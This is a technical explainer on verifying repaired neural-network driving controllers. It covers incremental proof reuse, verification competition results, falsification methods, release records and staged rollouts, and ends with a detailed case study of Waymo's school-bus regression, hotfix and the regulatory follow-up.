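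*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) reuses this tree for the updated network. Its tool, IVAN, starts from the final cases of the old proof and leaves out splits that had helped little. In an example with four ReLU units, a fresh proof requires nine bounds, starting from the old cases requires five, and also leaving out the weak splits requires three. IVAN recalculates these bounds for the updated network, so an unsuitable tree wastes time but cannot lead to a false proof.

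The table shows average speeds for five image classifiers, relative to a fresh proof. A figure below 1 means that reuse was slower.

| Change to the network | Relative speed |
|---|---|
| Weights rounded to 16 bits | 1.9 to 4.4 |
| Weights rounded to 8 bits | 1.3 to 2.0 |
| Every weight changed at random by 2% | 1.3 to 2.0 |
| Every weight changed at random by 5% | 0.6 to 1.6 |
| Every weight changed at random by 10% | 0.6 to 1.1 |

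The largest speedup for a single proof was a factor of 43, where the tree shrank from 345 cases to 28. Proofs that were already quick gained little or became slightly slower. With random changes of 10%, reuse was slower for four of the five networks because the old splits no longer suited the changed network. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes the same limit for another type of verifier, which can reuse many results after a small change but may need extra work after a large one.

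None of the changes in the table was a safety repair. Ugare and colleagues expect fine-tuning to change a network less than their 2% test did, which would favour reusing the old proof, but reuse could help less if the policy is heavily retrained. IVAN also requires the new network to have the same architecture as the old one, so it cannot directly reuse a proof after developers add a patch network.

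These savings are for single networks, without a physical system in the loop. In a closed loop, a small change to an early action shifts all the later boxes. ReachECO handles this simply, by reusing the boxes before the earliest affected step and restarting from there, which saves most when the repair affects only the end of a run.

Testers who check one repaired policy over many starting regions can also reuse combinations of cases that the verifier has already ruled out. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) does this for a fixed network, under conditions that keep the new proof valid.

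### The sizes that current tools can handle

The largest verified networks are far larger than the largest verified controllers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools that analyse networks in isolation. One test network, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters, but the questions about it are narrow, such as whether small changes to the pixels of one picture can change its label. The network that advises pilots on avoiding other aircraft has only about 13,000 parameters and five inputs, but its requirements cover wide ranges of those inputs.

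A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The competition's leading tool tried to answer 60,000 questions about six much smaller image classifiers that had been trained specifically to be easy to verify. It failed to answer 5% of them within 1,000 seconds each, and 14% of those about the hardest network.

The closed-loop competition used much smaller networks, with at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. Four tools attempted 12 benchmarks, and none could verify the docking controller over its full starting set, although the run lasts only 40 steps and simulations look safe. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to a speed limit that varies with distance. Kresse and colleagues proved their own docking policies safe from a larger starting set and over a much longer run, probably because a policy with one action per cell is easier to analyse.

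Frequent actions also make a proof harder, because the boxes can grow at every step. In a pole-balancing benchmark, the controller acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, or 500 times. CORA verified it only after its developers shrank each starting range to 40% of its original length.

A safety certificate, such as the barrier certificate described earlier, marks out a set of safe states. The verifier only has to show that one step from any state in the set always stays inside it, so it doesn't have to follow the boxes through a whole run. The 2026 network competition included certificates for nine control tasks, each with only two to six state variables. Proof is therefore realistic for a braking controller whose inputs are a gap and a speed, but not yet for a policy that drives from camera images.

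### Combining a simplified model with a search

When a policy is too complex to verify directly, testers can check a simplified model of it and use the result to guide a search. *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration* (Le, Shefin and colleagues, 2025) does this in three stages.

The method first groups similar states from recorded runs and builds a graph that shows how often the policy moves from one group to another. A second network, trained on the same records, estimates the risk in each group. A program called a model checker then calculates whether the policy in the graph has at least the required probability of reaching its goal without entering an unsafe group.

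If the model checker finds no violation, the search starts from the recorded states with the highest estimated risk. It uses five further networks to estimate how familiar each state is. When their outputs agree closely, the state probably resembles the recorded data, so the search shifts it towards less familiar states. The search reports a violation when the estimated risk passes a threshold.

Le and colleagues tested the method on two navigation tasks after adding a safety shield, a backup policy that takes over when the estimated risk is high. The search still found 63 violations in one task and 57 in the other, down from 94 and 86 before the shield. The model checker found none in either task, so a tester who relied on it alone would have judged both repairs complete.

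The graph can miss failures because it contains only transitions that someone recorded. The boxes in reachability analysis include every reachable state of the model they cover, so they cannot miss a failure in that model, though they can raise false alarms. The graph can also raise false alarms. In a third task, insulin dosing, its action matched the policy's in only 37% of the groups. Le and colleagues treat any violation in the graph as certain proof that the policy is unsafe, but testers should first reproduce it in the simulator. They should do the same for violations from the search, since a high estimated risk is only a prediction.

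The method comes with a probabilistic guarantee that the chance of missing a violation is at most δ. It rests on three assumptions:

- Every unsafe run either appears in the graph or starts in a group flagged as high-risk.
- The risk estimate is within a fixed error of the true risk for every state and action.
- The familiarity check recognises unfamiliar states, except with probability δ.

The guarantee concerns how well the method detects violations, so δ is not the probability that the policy fails. The first two assumptions are very strong because they must hold in places where nobody has data. The proof also assumes that the search will explore any region it identifies as unfamiliar. The bound has no term for the number of runs, so it would be the same for one run as for a million. The experiments are good evidence that the search finds failures the model checker misses, but the theorem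 is little reason to trust a search that finds no failures.

### What a proof leaves open

A correct proof can be useless if its equations do not match the real system. The cruise-control proof assumes that the car ahead never changes speed, so it does not cover a driver who brakes, speeds up and brakes again. It also allows a relative braking of 100 metres per second squared, about ten times the acceleration of gravity. Even a proof that assumed a realistic 8 metres per second squared would not apply on a wet road that reduced braking to 6. A car closing at 20 metres per second would then need 33 metres to stop instead of 25. Verifiers can use a range of braking values, such as 6 to 8, but this makes the boxes larger and a false alarm more likely.

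A small difference in how verification tools model timing can reverse their results. In one pendulum task, three tools modeled the controller as updating its action at fixed intervals and proved that it meets its requirement. A fourth tool, immrax, modeled the action as changing continuously and found a violation. Testers need to verify the timing that the real system uses.

The requirement may leave out something that matters. For example, the cruise-control proof rules out a collision but allows a gap of one millimetre. The proof also doesn't show that the car still does its job, so testers should measure task performance and replay past successes even after a proof.

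The deployed software can also differ from the network that the verifier analysed. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. The organisers of the 2026 network competition created a separate category for counterexamples that break a requirement only when an error of up to 0.0001 is allowed in the output. A policy proved safe by a margin smaller than such an error could fail once deployed, so testers should require a larger margin. Kresse and colleagues reduce this problem by using policies that run as exact digital circuits and patches that are also exact.

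Verifiers have bugs too. Eight of the 13 tools in the network competition gave at least one wrong answer or left out a required counterexample. An early prototype accounted for 955 of these errors, but the winning tool also had one. Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require proofs that a separate program can check.

Until such proofs are common, testers can verify the policy with two unrelated tools and compare the boxes with simulated runs. If any run from the starting set leaves the boxes, the verifier's and simulator's results are inconsistent. ACT, one of the competing tools, similarly checks its own bounds against sample runs of a network. The simulated runs should use the exact file that will go into the car, so that the comparison can also catch errors introduced by converting or compressing the network after the proof.

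## Deciding on release and checking the fix in use

The proofs and searches described so far apply to a model of the road, so somebody still has to decide whether they justify putting the repaired policy into real cars. A release record collects the evidence for that decision, and investigators can later compare that evidence with what happened in use. The entries below are invented examples of what the braking controller's record might contain.

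| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policy version | Version 3, with a checksum of the file that goes into the car |
| Requirement | The gap never falls below 2 metres within 10 seconds |
| Search space | Gap and closing speed from 0 to 1, dry road, one named simulator version |
| Searches and budgets | Bayesian optimisation with five seeds and 1,500 runs each; random search with 1,500 runs |
| Old failures | All twenty recorded failures and their nearby copies pass |
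| New failures | Version 2 caused four; version 3 passes all four |
| Random tests | 46,050 passes, on the second of five permitted samples |
| Proof | Safe for gaps above 0.2 if the car ahead keeps a constant speed |
| Untested conditions | Wet roads, dirty sensors, a car ahead that brakes and speeds up again |
| Who accepts the remaining risk | The head of vehicle safety, with name and date |

A checksum is a short code calculated from a file, and it almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file. Without it, investigators may not know whether a car in an incident was running the version the testers checked. The list of untested conditions shows operators where they have no evidence yet. Whoever accepts the risk needs the authority to refuse, and should not be one of the developers who made the repair.

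NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter from the US road-safety regulator to Waymo, covers many of the same points. For every relevant software change, the agency asked for the versions before and after, the reason, which vehicles received it, and whether Waymo had withdrawn the old version. For every test, it asked for the criteria, their values and the findings. It also asked about two things that are easy to leave out of a record: how remote workers help the cars, and how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus, the situation in question.

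### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, operators install the new policy in a few cars and add more only if those cars do well. The length of each stage should depend on exposure, meaning how often the cars meet the situation the repair concerns. The table assumes that each car closes on a slower car 300 times in two weeks. The last column gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate when the sample contains no failures.

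| Stage | Cars | Encounters in two weeks | Bound on the failure rate if none fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, with safety drivers | 10 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 100 | 30,000 | 0.01% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 300,000 | 0.001% |

The bounds are approximate, because encounters on the same street or in the same storm are not independent.

Before the first car goes out, operators should decide what would make them withdraw the new version. They might withdraw it at once after a collision that the braking controller could have avoided. After a gap of 1.9 metres, they might only pause the expansion until testers have reproduced the run. Going back to the old version would bring back its twenty known failures, so operators also need a third option, such as keeping the cars out of the conditions where they fail.

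Waymo has restricted its cars in this way for other faults. In one recall report, Waymo says it limited freeway driving until it could find and address the root causes (NHTSA, 2026). It began updating the software on 16 June 2026 and began to resume freeway driving nine days later. In another case, cars could drive into standing water on faster roads, and Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it developed a remedy (NHTSA, 2026).

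### Waymo's school-bus fix

Waymo did not restrict its cars around school buses. According to the recall report it filed with NHTSA, its software includes features that keep a car from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. The release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do, and Waymo deployed it widely in mid-September. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were in its way, and drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The features had not caused this problem before the August release.

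Waymo found this regression by monitoring its cars in use. The first event it later tied to the fault was on 22 September. In October, its engineers investigated a rise in the rate of such events and identified the cause. On 30 October, its Field Safety Committee decided to deploy a hotfix, a change outside the normal release schedule, to stop the software from prioritizing clearing the way over staying still. The hotfix reached all 3,067 affected vehicles in stages between 5 and 17 November, after what Waymo calls "successful validation". The report doesn't describe the scenarios, budgets or pass criteria used. On 2 December, Waymo's Safety Board decided to conduct a recall.

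A 12-day rollout was too short for traffic citations in one city to show whether the hotfix worked. The Austin school district's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter to Waymo, gives an average of 1.5 violations a week. At that rate, even if every Waymo car in Austin had received the hotfix on the first day, it would have taken two weeks without a violation to make an unchanged rate implausible. If only a tenth of the cars had received it, it would have taken twenty weeks. Waymo had more data than the district because it also monitors cars in other cities and detects events that lead to no citation.

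The district counted 19 violations, five of them after Waymo assured it in a letter of 5 November that software updates were in place. The district concluded that the updates were not working. But according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* (2025), all 19 happened by 14 November, three days before the rollout ended, so the cars in those five incidents may still have been running the old software. In its letter, NHTSA asks for the exact software version in each incident, which would show whether they were.

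The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped driving during those hours (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo refused to stop, and it believed the update had already made its cars better than human drivers at stopped school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

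In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, safety engineer Koopman argues that a company whose cars repeatedly fail in a situation should treat that situation as outside the conditions the cars are designed for. Koopman suggests several ways to do this, such as avoiding scheduled bus stops when buses use them. Waymo would have lost some trips under such a restriction, but it would have protected children whether or not the hotfix worked.

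### When the failure involves a remote worker

On the morning of 12 January 2026, eight weeks after the rollout ended, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker replied "No", although the bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out, and the car drove past it. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. The board has not yet determined the probable cause.

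This scenario could have passed a test of the driving policy alone, because the car stopped. It could also have passed in a simulation where the remote worker always answers correctly. The system that failed also included the worker, the wording of the question, the pictures on the worker's screen and the rule that let the car go after a "No".

Testers can include the worker's reply in the scenario and vary it, such as by making it right, wrong, late or missing. They then have to decide whether the car must stay still after a wrong reply. If it must, they can search for runs in which it moves. If the design instead relies on the worker to be right, they need to measure how often workers make mistakes, for example by mixing recorded scenes with known answers into the workers' normal tasks.

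Even rare mistakes by workers add up across a fleet. Suppose a policy handles every school bus correctly by itself but asks workers for help in 2% of encounters, and they wrongly tell it to proceed in 0.5% of those cases. The whole system then fails once in 10,000 encounters. A fleet with 5,000 encounters a week would illegally pass a stopped bus about once every two weeks, although no search of the policy alone could find a failure.

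### Whether the rate of violations fell

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports, quoting the agency's filing, that "a majority" of the incidents NHTSA had identified in its earlier investigation happened after 17 November 2025. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the agency will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. A query can lead to a demand for a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed.

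The later incidents show that the violations did not stop, but most incidents can come after a fix even when it worked fairly well. Suppose a fleet has 20 incidents in 20,000 encounters before a fix and 30 in 90,000 afterwards. Then 60% of the incidents come after the fix, although the rate has fallen from one in 1,000 encounters to one in 3,000. NHTSA keeps its total number of incidents confidential, so outsiders cannot make this calculation for Waymo.

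The Austin counts are a rough check. By mid-January the district had recorded 24 violations, the latest on 12 January, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin*. The last period in the table includes an assumed three weeks of school holidays.

| Period | Violations | School weeks | Violations per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 August to 4 November, before the hotfix | 14 | 11 | 1.3 |
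| 5 to 14 November, during the rollout | 5 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| 15 November to 12 January, almost all after the rollout | 5 | 5 | 1.0 |

The last period had five violations, compared with about six expected at the rate before the hotfix. This doesn't suggest a large improvement, but the numbers are too small to rule one out, because even if the hotfix had halved the rate, there would be an 18% chance of five or more violations. The number of Waymo cars in Austin may also have changed.

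Waymo replied to the query that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. It also told reporters that it favours further discussion of how recalls should work for software that changes over time (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). If the statement about citations is complete, Waymo received none in roughly 20 school weeks. At one violation a week, Austin alone would have recorded about 20 in that time, so luck could not explain a total of zero. The 95% upper bound on the rate would be 0.15 violations a week, about an eighth of the rate before the hotfix.

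This would be strong evidence that the cars have improved since the winter, provided the district kept recording and ticketing violations as before. It would not show that the November 2025 hotfix was adequate, because later software changes may have caused the improvement. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told senators that the company had made many such changes since the Austin incidents, CBS News reports. Citations can also miss incidents, as they did with the first event that Waymo tied to the fault.

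Public figures on how often Waymo's cars encounter school buses are vague. The cars were driving about two million miles a week in October 2025, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), but most of those miles involve no school bus. Peña spoke of "thousands of school bus encounters every single week". That figure covers the whole country, so dividing Austin's violations by it would understate Austin's failure rate.

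Comparisons with human drivers have the same problem. A fair comparison would divide each group's violations by its encounters with stopped school buses. Waymo's 24 violations look negligible as a raw count, since drivers of all kinds illegally pass Austin's school buses a little over 7,000 times a year, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Waymo looks far worse in Koopman's per-vehicle comparison, which gives it a rate of 12% (24 violations for a local fleet of about 200 cars) and human drivers about 1%. But a robotaxi spends much more of the day on the road than a private car, so it probably meets more buses.

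### What caused the later incidents

Some evidence suggests that Waymo's cars had more than one fault. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) reports six cases in Atlanta since May 2025, and any that happened before the August release must have had another cause. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, but cameras had recorded 19 violations in Austin alone by the date of the last citation. Koopman adds that in many of the videos the car did not visibly stop or slow down, which doesn't fit the fault described in the recall report. If he is right, the hotfix could have worked as intended and still left other faults unfixed.

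Waymo could investigate each later incident by replaying the recorded scene on three versions of its software. If a remote worker replied to the car during the incident, the replay would use the correct reply.

| Before the August release | August release | Version in the incident | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| passes | fails | fails | The hotfix did not fully remove the fault |
| fails | fails | fails | An older fault remains |
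| passes | passes | fails | The hotfix or a later change caused a new failure |
| passes | passes | passes | The cause lies outside the policy, or the simulator leaves it out |

The 12 January incident might belong in the bottom row, although a replay could also show that the software should not have needed to ask. Public documents do not show whether Waymo has run such replays, which searches it ran before releasing the hotfix, or whether the later incidents had the same cause as the earlier ones.
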